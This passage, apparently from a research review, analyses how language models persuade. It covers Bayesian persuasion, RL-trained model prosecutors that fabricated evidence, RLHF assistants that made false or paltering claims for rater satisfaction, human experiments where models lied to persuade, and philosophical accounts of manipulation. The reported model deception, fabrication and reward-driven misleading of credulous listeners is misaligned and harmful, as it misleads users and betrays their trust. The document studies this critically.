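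The study therefore shows that training increased lying or something close to it, but not how it affected selective disclosure. Wei and colleagues could find out from data they already have. In their auditing prompt, they ask for a list of the evidence items each argument used. Comparing that list with the file would show how much evidence the prosecutor withheld and whether most of it was evidence of innocence.

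### Checking the gains against Bayes' rule

A well-informed Bayesian's beliefs average out to her prior under every disclosure policy, so a Sender whose reward is the rise in her belief earns nothing from her on average, whether or not it is honest. Apart from the small format score, the Old Bailey prosecutors earned reward only because the juror was not a well-informed Bayesian.

The stubborn juror began at 10 percent and, after training, ended at 96 percent on average. An average that high requires the juror to finish above 50 percent in at least 92 of every 100 games. By contrast, with the same 10 percent prior, the prosecutor's best policy under commitment could bring a well-informed judge to 50 percent in only 20 of every 100 cases. Even the untrained models left the juror at 59 and 47 percent on average, so the juror was easy to mislead before training began.

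The juror was told to start from a 10 percent prior, which wasn't an estimate of how many Old Bailey defendants were guilty. If most were guilty, some of the rise in the juror's belief brought it closer to the truth. Wei and colleagues don't compare the juror's beliefs with the historical verdicts. But an average belief of 96 percent would be accurate only if almost every defendant was guilty, and invented evidence can't have helped the juror tell the guilty from the innocent.

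Cheng and You's seven-point ratings allow a similar check. If the ratings followed belief exactly, a well-informed Bayesian's average rating wouldn't rise. With rounding, the Sender can raise the average somewhat by aiming for beliefs at which the Receiver just rounds up to the next number. If the Receiver reports the whole number nearest to the position it expects to be right, the payoff plot is a staircase. Its concave closure is always less than one point above the staircase, so the average gain is less than one point.

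The trained Sender's gain of 0.38 against the Llama Receiver is within this limit, but its gain of 1.67 against Mistral exceeds it, as did the untrained model's 1.34. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.27 against the Llama Receiver also exceeds it. The Receivers in these cases can't have been well-informed Bayesians either.

As some evidence on the other side, Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama Receiver. The reviewers judged that the Receiver had moved in a reasonable direction 77 percent of the time after the first round and 85 percent after the third. But they judged each reaction in light of the message before it. Each reaction can look sensible while the Receiver's average belief is still too high, if the messages contain false facts or the Receiver doesn't allow for what the Sender left out. A better test would have the Sender argue for each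 claim in one conversation and for its opposite in another. If the Receiver moved substantially toward both on average, it couldn't be updating correctly, whichever claims were true.

### When the Receiver adapts too

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), both sides learn. One game is the prosecutor's, with the same 30 percent prior, except that he presents existing evidence selectively instead of designing an investigation. In another, a professor writes recommendation letters to an employer who wants to hire only strong students, and a third of the students are strong.

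Only the models' prompts change, not their weights. Each side has a pool of prompts that control things like the tone of a letter. In each round, the program works out how often each side should use each of its prompts, given what the other side is doing. A language model then looks for a new prompt that does better against the opponent's current mix and adds it to the pool. The search ends when neither side can find an improvement. After ten rounds, neither side could gain much by switching to its best response.

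In the one-shot games, to stand in for commitment, the Receiver sees the parts of the prompt that shape the Sender's messages. The Sender learned to describe guilty defendants and strong students accurately every time, as the theory recommends, and to misdescribe some of the others. Li and colleagues call these misdescriptions lies, but the best policy under commitment requires them. The professor, for example, has to praise half of the weak students.

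The Sender's behavior changed when the same two parties met repeatedly and the Receiver could remember earlier rounds. The Sender leaned toward honesty at first, then learned that deception brought more reward. When it deceived too often, the Receiver retaliated, and the Sender settled on a relatively low rate of deception. A Receiver can retaliate by ignoring the messages, so that the Sender gains nothing by sending them. Li and colleagues compare the result to bargaining, because the Sender's policy works only if the Receiver goes along with it.

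Some of this honesty in the main experiment may have come from the models' earlier training rather than from the Receiver's reactions. Li and colleagues used models whose developers had already trained them to be honest and helpful, and found them reluctant to hide information. To speed up the search, they had another model score how well each message obscured the truth, then had the Sender revise it. When they switched to a model without that earlier training, the Sender's honesty about guilty defendants and strong students no longer always reached 100 percent.

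The difference between these Senders and the Old Bailey prosecutors also can't be attributed entirely to the Receiver, because Wei and colleagues changed the weights of small models, while Li and colleagues only searched for better prompts, and the two papers count lies differently. Better evidence of the Receiver's effect comes from within the repeated game, where the rate of deception fell after the Receiver began to retaliate.

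### Training for satisfaction

Rather than training models on how far they change someone's mind, developers more often train them on people's ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how RLHF affects a shopping assistant when the ratings reflect a customer's immediate satisfaction. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth.

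In a test by Liang and colleagues, a shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the products' prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it told the shopper that the product had the feature. The results for Llama-3-8b were as follows.

| What the assistant's information shows | Says the product has the feature: before RLHF | After RLHF |
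|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test, so if the assistant had said yes every time, its information would have supported 33 percent of its positive statements. Before RLHF, it supported 73 percent. Afterwards, it supported only 39 percent, so close to 33 percent that a shopper who knew this would have little reason to listen to the assistant.

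The assistant hadn't simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers in a multiple-choice question, and found that its claims had drifted away from them. They summarise this in a Bullshit Index,

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a statement, $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 for a model that always reports its beliefs and 1 for one whose claims have no connection with them. It is also 0 for a model that always says the opposite of what it believes, because such a liar pays close attention to the truth. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

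A careful speaker can also have a high index. Suppose an informed prosecutor carries out his best policy from the commitment case. The correlation between his beliefs and his claims is 0.53, so his index is 0.47, even though he has calculated exactly how often to lie.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, increased along with the false claims. It rose by 57.8 percent and unverified claims rose by 55.6 percent, while empty rhetoric and evasive wording rose by less. On two wider sets of questions, paltering rose by only 7.9 and 4.1 percent. Another language model labelled the responses. People often disagreed about what counted as paltering or empty rhetoric, but whenever at least 80 percent of them agreed, the labelling model agreed with them.

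Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each tactic reduced the value customers got from their decisions, holding the other tactics fixed. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. An audit only for unsupported statements would therefore have missed the tactic that had become the most harmful.

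Models can shift in this direction without further training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four tactics became more common. GPT-4o-mini's unverified claims rose by 26.1 percent and its paltering by 9.7 percent. In political conversations, evasive wording was the most common tactic, perhaps because a vague statement about a disputed question is hard to prove wrong.

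Neither form of training led the models to replace lying with selective disclosure. The Old Bailey prosecutors fabricated more, and the shopping assistant made more false claims and more misleading true ones. In both cases, the Receiver or rater who gave the rewards had no way to penalize the lies.

### When lying beats selection

Suppose some judges believe whatever they hear, and the rest know the prosecutor's policy and follow Bayes' rule. The prosecutor can't tell which are which. If he calls every defendant guilty, the credulous judges always convict and the informed ones never do. If he follows his best policy under commitment, both kinds convict 60 percent of defendants. Calling everyone guilty is therefore better for him only if more than 60 percent of the judges are credulous.

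The break-even point equals the prosecutor's conviction rate under commitment, so it falls when judges start out more convinced of innocence. If only 10 percent of defendants were guilty, his best policy would win 20 percent of cases, and lying would be better once more than 20 percent of judges were credulous. This may help explain why the stubborn juror provoked more fabrication than the neutral one. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt but takes the prosecutor's evidence at face value can still be deceived, and the prosecutor gains less by being truthful.

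Rewarding changes in belief, as Wei and colleagues did, makes lying even more attractive. The informed judges' average belief stays the same whatever the prosecutor says, so he loses nothing by lying to them, and lying is worthwhile even if only one judge in a hundred is credulous. If the reward depended on verdicts, lying would lose him the convictions he could otherwise get from the informed judges. A Sender that could recognise the credulous judges, perhaps from their questions, could avoid that loss by lying only to them.

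Selective disclosure becomes the better choice when the Receiver knows the Sender's policy or can learn it from experience, as in Li and colleagues' repeated game. A penalty can have the same effect, and it can be smaller when the true evidence is stronger. Suppose true evidence would bring a juror's belief in guilt to 45 percent and a forged confession would bring it to 95 percent. If the Sender's reward equals that belief, the forgery adds 0.5, so if auditors catch one forgery in five, a penalty above 2.5 will deter it. If true evidence could bring the juror to 85 percent, a penalty above 0.5 would be enough.

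The Receiver's questions matter too. An assistant has plenty of room to mislead a shopper with true statements if she asks whether a phone is good, but little if she asks whether it supports 5G. The direct question is likely to get her the truth if lying carries a penalty. Without one, the assistant may lie, as the trained assistant did in 68 percent of the cases where the product lacked the feature.

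## Language models persuading people

In most of the training experiments, the listener that rewarded lies was a language model. People might be harder to fool, since they know things about the world and have reason to be wary of a persuader. Experiments with human listeners show how much that protects them, and how much influence a model loses when it has to be truthful.

### An adviser that is always wrong

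In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a bathtub full to the brim will overflow when a block of ice floating in it melts (it won't). Participants answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

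The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and explicitly allowed it to state falsehoods. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The first three experiments used 671 psychology students, and the fourth used 386 American adults, some of whom played the adviser.

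The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's starting position | Learns the correct answer after each conversation | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (about 22% confident) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (about 22% confident) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Correct and 95% confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
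| Correct and 95% confident | No | 38% | 48% |

Unsure participants would have switched about 40 percent of the time by chance, and confident ones about 3 percent. Participants relied less on a bad adviser only if the researchers told them the correct answers. Otherwise, they relied on the model just as much after it gave four wrong answers in a row.

Suppose judges followed the prosecutor as readily as these participants followed a model that had been wrong four times. If he called every defendant guilty, he would win 89 percent of cases before unsure judges who never learn the truth, and 21 percent before confident judges who do. His best policy under commitment wins 60 percent, so lying would help him only with the first group.

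Even participants who recognised a bad adviser couldn't tell why it was bad. Those who had learned the correct answers rated the always-wrong model about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). Someone who attributes falsehoods to error has less reason to ask what the adviser is leaving out.

Defending the correct answer helped the model mainly when it was persuading confident participants. Jones and colleagues estimate that it raised the model's success rate by about 1 percentage point with participants who were 50 percent confident, and by 17 points with those who were 90 percent confident.

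Models were also more persuasive than people. In the fourth experiment, they persuaded 83 percent of participants, compared with 65 percent for human advisers. In the final conversation, models defending a false answer succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. People did worst, at 26 percent, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected at the start.

### Lies and misleading statements in the transcripts

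To find out how the advisers persuaded, Jones and colleagues had another language model label 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. Model advisers made false statements in 51 percent of their conversations and misleading ones in 37 percent, compared with 49 and 25 percent for human advisers. Advisers misled without also saying something false in only 51 conversations, or 1.4 percent.

The task gave the models little choice between lies and misleading truths, because a model assigned a wrong answer has to defend a false statement, and restating that answer counts as a false claim under the labelling instructions. Models made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer and 7 percent of those in which they defended a right one. The 51 percent therefore mostly reflects how often the researchers assigned a wrong answer, rather than a preference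 for lies. A question with two answers, like the shopper's question about 5G, leaves little room for misleading truths.

The line between "misleading" and "false" is also blurred. "You should pick B!" counts as misleading, and so does naming a real scientific principle and applying it wrongly, which many people would call false. Two human raters who labelled 140 conversations often disagreed about misleading statements. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36, compared with 0.76 for false statements.

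When the model disagreed with the participant, its odds of winning them over (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.51 times as high if it had made a misleading statement. For example, that is the difference between succeeding 70 percent of the time and 78 percent. The comparison adjusts for the participant's initial confidence, the experiment and whether the model's answer was true. False statements didn't predict success in the same way, but whether the model made them depended so closely on its assigned answer that there was little left to compare.

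The odds ratio measures only an association. Jones and colleagues chose which answer the model defended but not its tactics, which the model selected during the conversation. A participant who is already wavering may ask fewer hard questions, and the model may then argue less carefully. In that case, the participant's openness would explain both the misleading statement and the successful persuasion.

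Jones and colleagues put the main tactics into a single statistical model, together with the participant's disagreement and probing questions, and misleading statements still predicted success, with an odds ratio of 1.58. They also analyzed the language model's opening message alone, controlling for what the participant had said before it. In that analysis, only flattery still predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. The second analysis better excludes the participant's influence on the language model, and it doesn't confirm that misleading statements work, although an opening message may leave little room for them. It would take an experiment that randomly assigned misleading statements to settle whether they work.

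### More claims, less accurate on average

On a political question, a persuader can usually find true facts for either side, so it can choose between selecting facts and inventing them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and gave each model one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. The advantage may not be the same everywhere. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a similar instruction with a simple one and found that the effect of prompting varied.

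Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, was told to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. For open models, picking the replies that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

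The falsehoods may have contributed little. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect when the total number of claims was held fixed. The most persuasive settings produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0 percent of them inaccurate. They therefore also produced more accurate claims, over 15 compared with about 5. Perhaps the share of inaccurate claims rose because a model pressed for more facts runs out of those it can state accurately.

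*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of models with people. The models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05.

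Among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Keeping the persuader to accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how requiring a model to be accurate affects its ability to persuade, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false, so a model that increased belief was nearly always making people's views less accurate.

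These are the results when the model had instructions to argue for the theory. Belief runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
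| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it about three fifths less effective at promoting the theories. The instruction made little difference when the model argued against them. Belief fell by 11.0 points with it and 12.9 points without it.

Some of the loss came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by roughly 8 points, or 64 percent of the standard model's effect. By these figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the loss, and the conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory account for the rest. The 64 percent may be slightly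 too high, since the model may have refused to defend the theories with the least evidence behind them.

The four newest models were allowed to invent evidence, but the ones that lied more were not more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 and raised belief in the theory the most. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it.

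Unlike Cheng and You's, these experiments also test Bayesian updating, because the researchers chose at random which side the model would take. The same unrestricted model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. Since most of the theories were false, the fall could be a reasonable correction of a mistaken starting point. The rise could not be, because a Bayesian who knew that the model's side was chosen at random would not, on average, have become more confident in false theories.

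Telling people that the model wants to persuade them may not help much. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models argue against theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points normally and by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the model would try to change their minds, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. It fell by only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. But these models were mostly arguing for the truth, so ignoring the warning did participants little harm. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested fuller warnings, which explained that a model may emphasise one side of an issue and, in one version, named the side it had been instructed to promote. It found that these warnings gave some protection.

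### Measuring what the model leaves out

Like the Old Bailey audit, the fact-checks in these experiments covered only what was said, not what was left out. Costello and colleagues conclude that their restricted model was paltering, because belief in mostly false theories still rose while few of its claims were false. They infer this from totals, but another of their results supports it. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall average.

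Omissions are hard to count in such experiments because the experiments don't control what information the persuader has, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave a model six facts in each of 160 scenarios, three favourable and three unfavourable, about a subject such as a financial product. The model summarised them once as a neutral assistant and once for an institution with an aim, such as getting more people to sign up. Across 12 model set-ups, the aim hardly affected which facts appeared in the summaries. At worst, the imbalance was equivalent to dropping one unfavourable fact from about one summary in eleven.

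Order and wording changed more. In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek v4 put a favourable fact before an unfavourable one 17 percentage points more often when it had an aim. All 12 set-ups also shifted toward wording that suited the institution, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900.

When given a short list of facts and an institution to please, these models framed the facts but rarely withheld any. Omissions are easy to avoid when summarizing six facts, but nobody could mention everything in an open conversation about a moon landing or a minimum wage. *JANUS* also scores the summaries rather than readers' beliefs, so it can't show how much the order and wording would sway a real reader.

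An experiment could combine the two designs by giving a model a closed file, letting it persuade people using only accurate claims, and then showing them the rest of the file. The distance their beliefs moved back would measure the effect of what the model withheld. Costello and colleagues ran a similar test with falsehoods. After their unrestricted model promoted a theory, another model rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it started. A model that told only selected truths would have left far fewer claims to rebut.

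## Judging whether selective disclosure is manipulation

Whether persuasion without lying is manipulation depends partly on how much the listener knows about the persuader's method, and the persuaders discussed so far differ in this. The prosecutor announces his investigation, keeps to it and faces a judge who follows Bayes' rule. The car seller mentions last week's cold start, leaves out the two breakdowns, and doesn't tell the buyer that he is choosing which facts to share. The fund seller withholds nothing, because the investor already has the ten-year record, but he offers an explanation that makes luck look like skill.

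### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they haven't agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Other proposals are based on the manipulator's state of mind.

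Literally bypassing reason would mean something like subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message changes what you buy without your thinking about it. None of the three persuaders does that. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The prosecutor hides nothing, since the judge knows both his policy and his motive. The car seller does hide his influence, unless the buyer could easily find out about the breakdowns. The fund seller states his explanation openly, but the investor can't see that the seller would have had an equally good explanation for any other record. However, openness doesn't settle whether influence is manipulative, since most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss.

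Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators use a person's own reasoning in a way that makes her respond less well to the reasons she has. Whether the prosecutor counts as a manipulator depends on which kind of reasons this definition covers. When the prosecutor reports "guilty" about an innocent man, the judge convicts him even though his innocence is a reason to acquit. But she doesn't know he is innocent, and she responds correctly to her evidence, which supports conviction and acquittal equally.

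Trickery includes deception but is broader. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short, and so does paying too much attention to something that matters little. The car seller causes both. If the fund seller knows that his explanation is only a story fitted to the record, he fits Claudia Mills's description of a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. If he believes the explanation, philosophers would disagree about whether he is manipulating his customers.

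The prosecutor is harder to classify. He chose his test because it produces false positives, and each one moves the judge's belief about an innocent person further from the truth. But he disguises nothing, and she is never more confident than her evidence warrants, so he has tricked her only if people can be tricked by a method they fully understand.

Pressure means making refusal unpleasant, as people do when they nag or threaten to sulk. None of the three persuaders does this, but they could still be manipulating people, because most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as one of several forms of manipulation.

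Michael Klenk defines manipulators as people who choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it shows her reasons to do what they want. The car seller and the fund seller fit this definition if they would say anything true that made the sale. The prosecutor does care whether his report gives the judge enough reason to convict, but only because she acquits if it doesn't. If she believed everything he said, he would skip the investigation and call every defendant guilty.

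| Definition | Prosecutor's announced policy | Car seller's undisclosed selection | Fund seller's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless the buyer could easily find out | Partly: the explanation is open, but how he chose it is not |
| Making someone respond worse to her reasons | Only if facts she can't see count as her reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if she can fall for a trick she understands | Yes | Yes, if he knows the explanation is weak |
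| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if it isn't enough to care about reasons as a means | Yes, if he cares only about the sale | Yes, if he would use any explanation that sold |

Klenk's definition suits trained models because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It may end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person used them, although nobody intended them. One solution is to call the algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care over how it would influence people.

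An outcome reward leaves that care out of the training signal. For example, the Old Bailey prosecutors' reward did not measure whether the juror had good reason to change its mind. This approach may be too broad, because a model trained with such a reward might count as manipulative even if it happened to win by presenting sound evidence.

One could also say that the prosecutor manipulates the judge's situation rather than her mind. Joel Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The prosecutor similarly uses the judge's rule of convicting at 50 percent to get convictions. But the psychiatrist knows the man is faking, while the judge thinks each defendant she convicts is as likely to be guilty as not.

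### Exploiting someone by informing her

David Thorstad's *Exploitative informing*, forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, defends the intuition that the judge has a complaint even though she knows everything about the policy. Thorstad thinks the prosecutor exploits her.

He moves the example to a civil court, where judges do decide on the balance of probabilities. Every week, a company called BigFarm sues to repossess a small farm. It owns 30 percent of the farms it claims but wins 60 percent of them by using an experiment that works exactly like the prosecutor's.

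Thorstad finds five features that make this exploitative. BigFarm has a power the judge lacks, because it can produce any Bayes-plausible mix of beliefs, while she can't gather her own evidence. It uses this power to manipulate her actions by choosing the mix most likely to produce a verdict in its favor. It also keeps all the value the experiment creates, which he calls surplus hogging. If the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and BigFarm gets 1 for a win, their average payoffs are as follows.

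| | Judge | BigFarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| BigFarm's experiment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| An experiment that always reveals the truth | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

He compares this with a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Many people turn down a nickel, or even two or three dollars, because they consider the split unfair.

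Choosing an experiment selfishly can also reduce the two parties' combined payoff. Suppose BigFarm has insurance that gives it 0.5 whenever it loses. It would still choose the same experiment, which now gives it 0.8 and the judge 0.7, for a total of 1.5. Revealing the truth would give BigFarm 0.65 and the judge 1, for a total of 1.65.

These totals add a judge's satisfaction with a just verdict to a company's satisfaction with a win, and there is no fixed way to weight one against the other. If BigFarm's payoffs counted three times as much, its own experiment would produce the larger total. The totals also leave out the farmers, who, out of every hundred farms, lose 30 that BigFarm doesn't own. But the judge gains nothing from BigFarm's experiment, whatever the weights.

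According to Thorstad, exploitation gets worse when the party who supplies the information also has other kinds of power. His example is a lawyer whom BigFarm pays only if she puts enough hours into a case. Four cases in five need 50 hours and the rest need 100, but nobody knows in advance which are which. Each hour costs her 1, and the payment is worth 75. She puts in 50 hours and expects to gain $0.8\times75-50=10$. Suppose BigFarm then promises to tell her, once she has worked 50 hours, whether the case needs more. If it does, she will carry on, because another 50 hours will earn her 75. She now finishes every case and expects to gain 15.

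But BigFarm sets the pay and can now cut it to 60. Without the promise, she would have turned down the work at that pay because she would have expected to lose 2. With the promise, she takes the work, finishes every case and expects to break even. BigFarm has told her only the truth, at the moment most useful to BigFarm. But the harm comes from the pay cut, which the information only makes possible.

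The last of the five features is a change in the kind of mistake the judge makes. She is still right in 70 percent of cases, but in the prosecutor's version she makes 30 wrongful convictions in every hundred cases instead of 30 wrongful acquittals. Thorstad regards this as manipulating her judgments in the Sender's favor.

The innocent people the judge convicts have the strongest complaint. The judge can hardly object to the exchange, because the example assumes that she considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. If she thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad, she would demand 90 percent certainty before convicting, and under the prosecutor's best policy she would convict only about three innocent people in a hundred cases.

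### Whether the judge is vulnerable

Thorstad uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's account of exploitation to argue that these features amount to exploitation. On this account, one party exploits another if they have a systematic relationship in which the first uses the second's vulnerability to extract a net benefit. Someone is vulnerable here if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from the other party, and depends on his choice to provide it. The judge lacks information, only the prosecutor can supply it, and he supplies it in the form that helps him most.

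A sender may have manipulated a receiver even if she agreed to hear his report and lost nothing by it. Suppose a hiker is dying of thirst, and a passerby offers her water in return for a lifetime of servitude. She accepts, and is better off than if he had walked on. Nearly all philosophers who write about exploitation agree that such a deal can still be exploitative.

The comparison depends on what the persuader already owes the audience. The passerby should have given the hiker water anyway, which is why his price is outrageous. A public prosecutor arguably owes the court a fair investigation, and a doctor owes her patient a full explanation. It is less clear that a shop assistant owes customers anything beyond not misleading them. If he was free to say nothing, it is harder to see how he wrongs them by saying something that leaves them no worse off.

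The argument also depends on the Receiver having no other good source of information. A shopper who can read independent reviews in two minutes isn't vulnerable in Vrousalis's sense. The charge is stronger against an assistant that people consult instead of looking things up, and stronger still if they have forgotten how to check.

### The theorem that free evidence can't hurt

If the prosecutor is exploiting the judge, may she refuse to listen? Two theorems suggest that she would have no reason to. I. J. Good showed in 1966 that a person who updates correctly can't expect to make worse decisions after receiving free evidence. Write $U(a,\mu)$ for the payoff she expects from action $a$ when her belief is $\mu$. Then

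$$\sum_m \tau(m)\max_a U(a,\mu_m)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_m \tau(m)\,U(a,\mu_m)\ =\ \max_a U(a,\mu_0)$$

The left side is her expected payoff when she chooses the best action after each message. The middle is her expected payoff when she has to take the same action whatever she hears, so it can't be higher. The middle equals the right side because her beliefs average to her prior. For the judge, the left side is $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.7$, the same as she gets with no report.

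Patrick Maher proved a similar result for the accuracy of beliefs in 1990. It holds for any strictly proper measure, meaning one by which a person always expects her own beliefs to score better than any others. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between a belief and the truth, is such a measure. With no report, the judge's expected squared error is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. Under the prosecutor's policy, it is

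$$0.6\times(0.5\times0.5)+0.4\times0=0.15$$

Thorstad calls the judge's gain from the prosecutor's policy slight, but the policy removes more than a quarter of her expected error. The ordinary laboratory test would lower that error only slightly further, to 0.143, yet it would make 80 of her 100 verdicts correct, compared with 70 under the prosecutor's policy. The prosecutor gives her almost as much information as the laboratory would, but arranges it so that none of it improves her decisions.

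### Reasons to refuse anyway

Thorstad offers several answers to the theorems, some better than others. The judge might care about calibration, which means, for example, that 30 percent of the things she is 30 percent sure of turn out to be true. She is already perfectly calibrated before the report, so it can't improve her calibration. She might also care about how many mistakes she makes, but the report doesn't reduce that number either. These answers only give her grounds to be indifferent to the report, and she would still lose some accuracy by turning it away.

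She could also reject the assumptions behind Good's theorem. Philosophers have argued that people who are averse to risk, or who aren't sure they will update correctly, can reasonably avoid free evidence. The second worry is more practical. The judge who neglects the base rate, for example, convicts when the correct probability of guilt is only 40 percent, so the prosecutor can get her to convict about 46 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. Her correct verdicts fall from 70 in a hundred to 54, so she would have done better to refuse the evidence.

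Alternatively, she could include unfairness among the things that make an outcome bad. If she dislikes taking part in her own exploitation, accepting the report has a drawback in itself, and Good's theorem no longer implies that she should accept it. This works, but anyone could justify refusing any evidence in the same way, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject such moves as trivial. Others would say that an act can be permissible even if it doesn't maximize anyone's expected payoff, in which case the theorem doesn't rule out refusing the report.

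A stronger answer is that the judge could bargain. Good's theorem compares hearing a given report with not hearing it, and takes the prosecutor's policy as fixed. But suppose the judge can announce beforehand that she will ignore any investigation that doesn't reveal the truth. If the prosecutor believes her, he will choose one that does, because he prefers 30 convictions to none, and all her verdicts will be correct. The threat is fairly believable because his favorite policy doesn't improve her verdicts, so she would get just as many right by ignoring it.

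None of this justifies the car seller's conduct, because Good's theorem applies to people who, like the judge, know the disclosure policy and update correctly, and few used-car buyers do both. Even a judge who believed every "guilty" from a prosecutor who said it about every defendant would be right in only 30 cases out of 100 instead of 70.

### Leaving out what might mislead

The car seller has an obviously bad motive, since he knows about the breakdowns and wants the buyer to think the car is reliable. It is harder to judge someone who leaves out facts because she sincerely thinks they would lead her listener away from the truth. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) gives the example of Anna, who defends a strong pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She avoids mentioning certain facts about fetal development because Bob would probably take them as reasons for caution,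 and she thinks he would be wrong to do so.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation, which has five conditions:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
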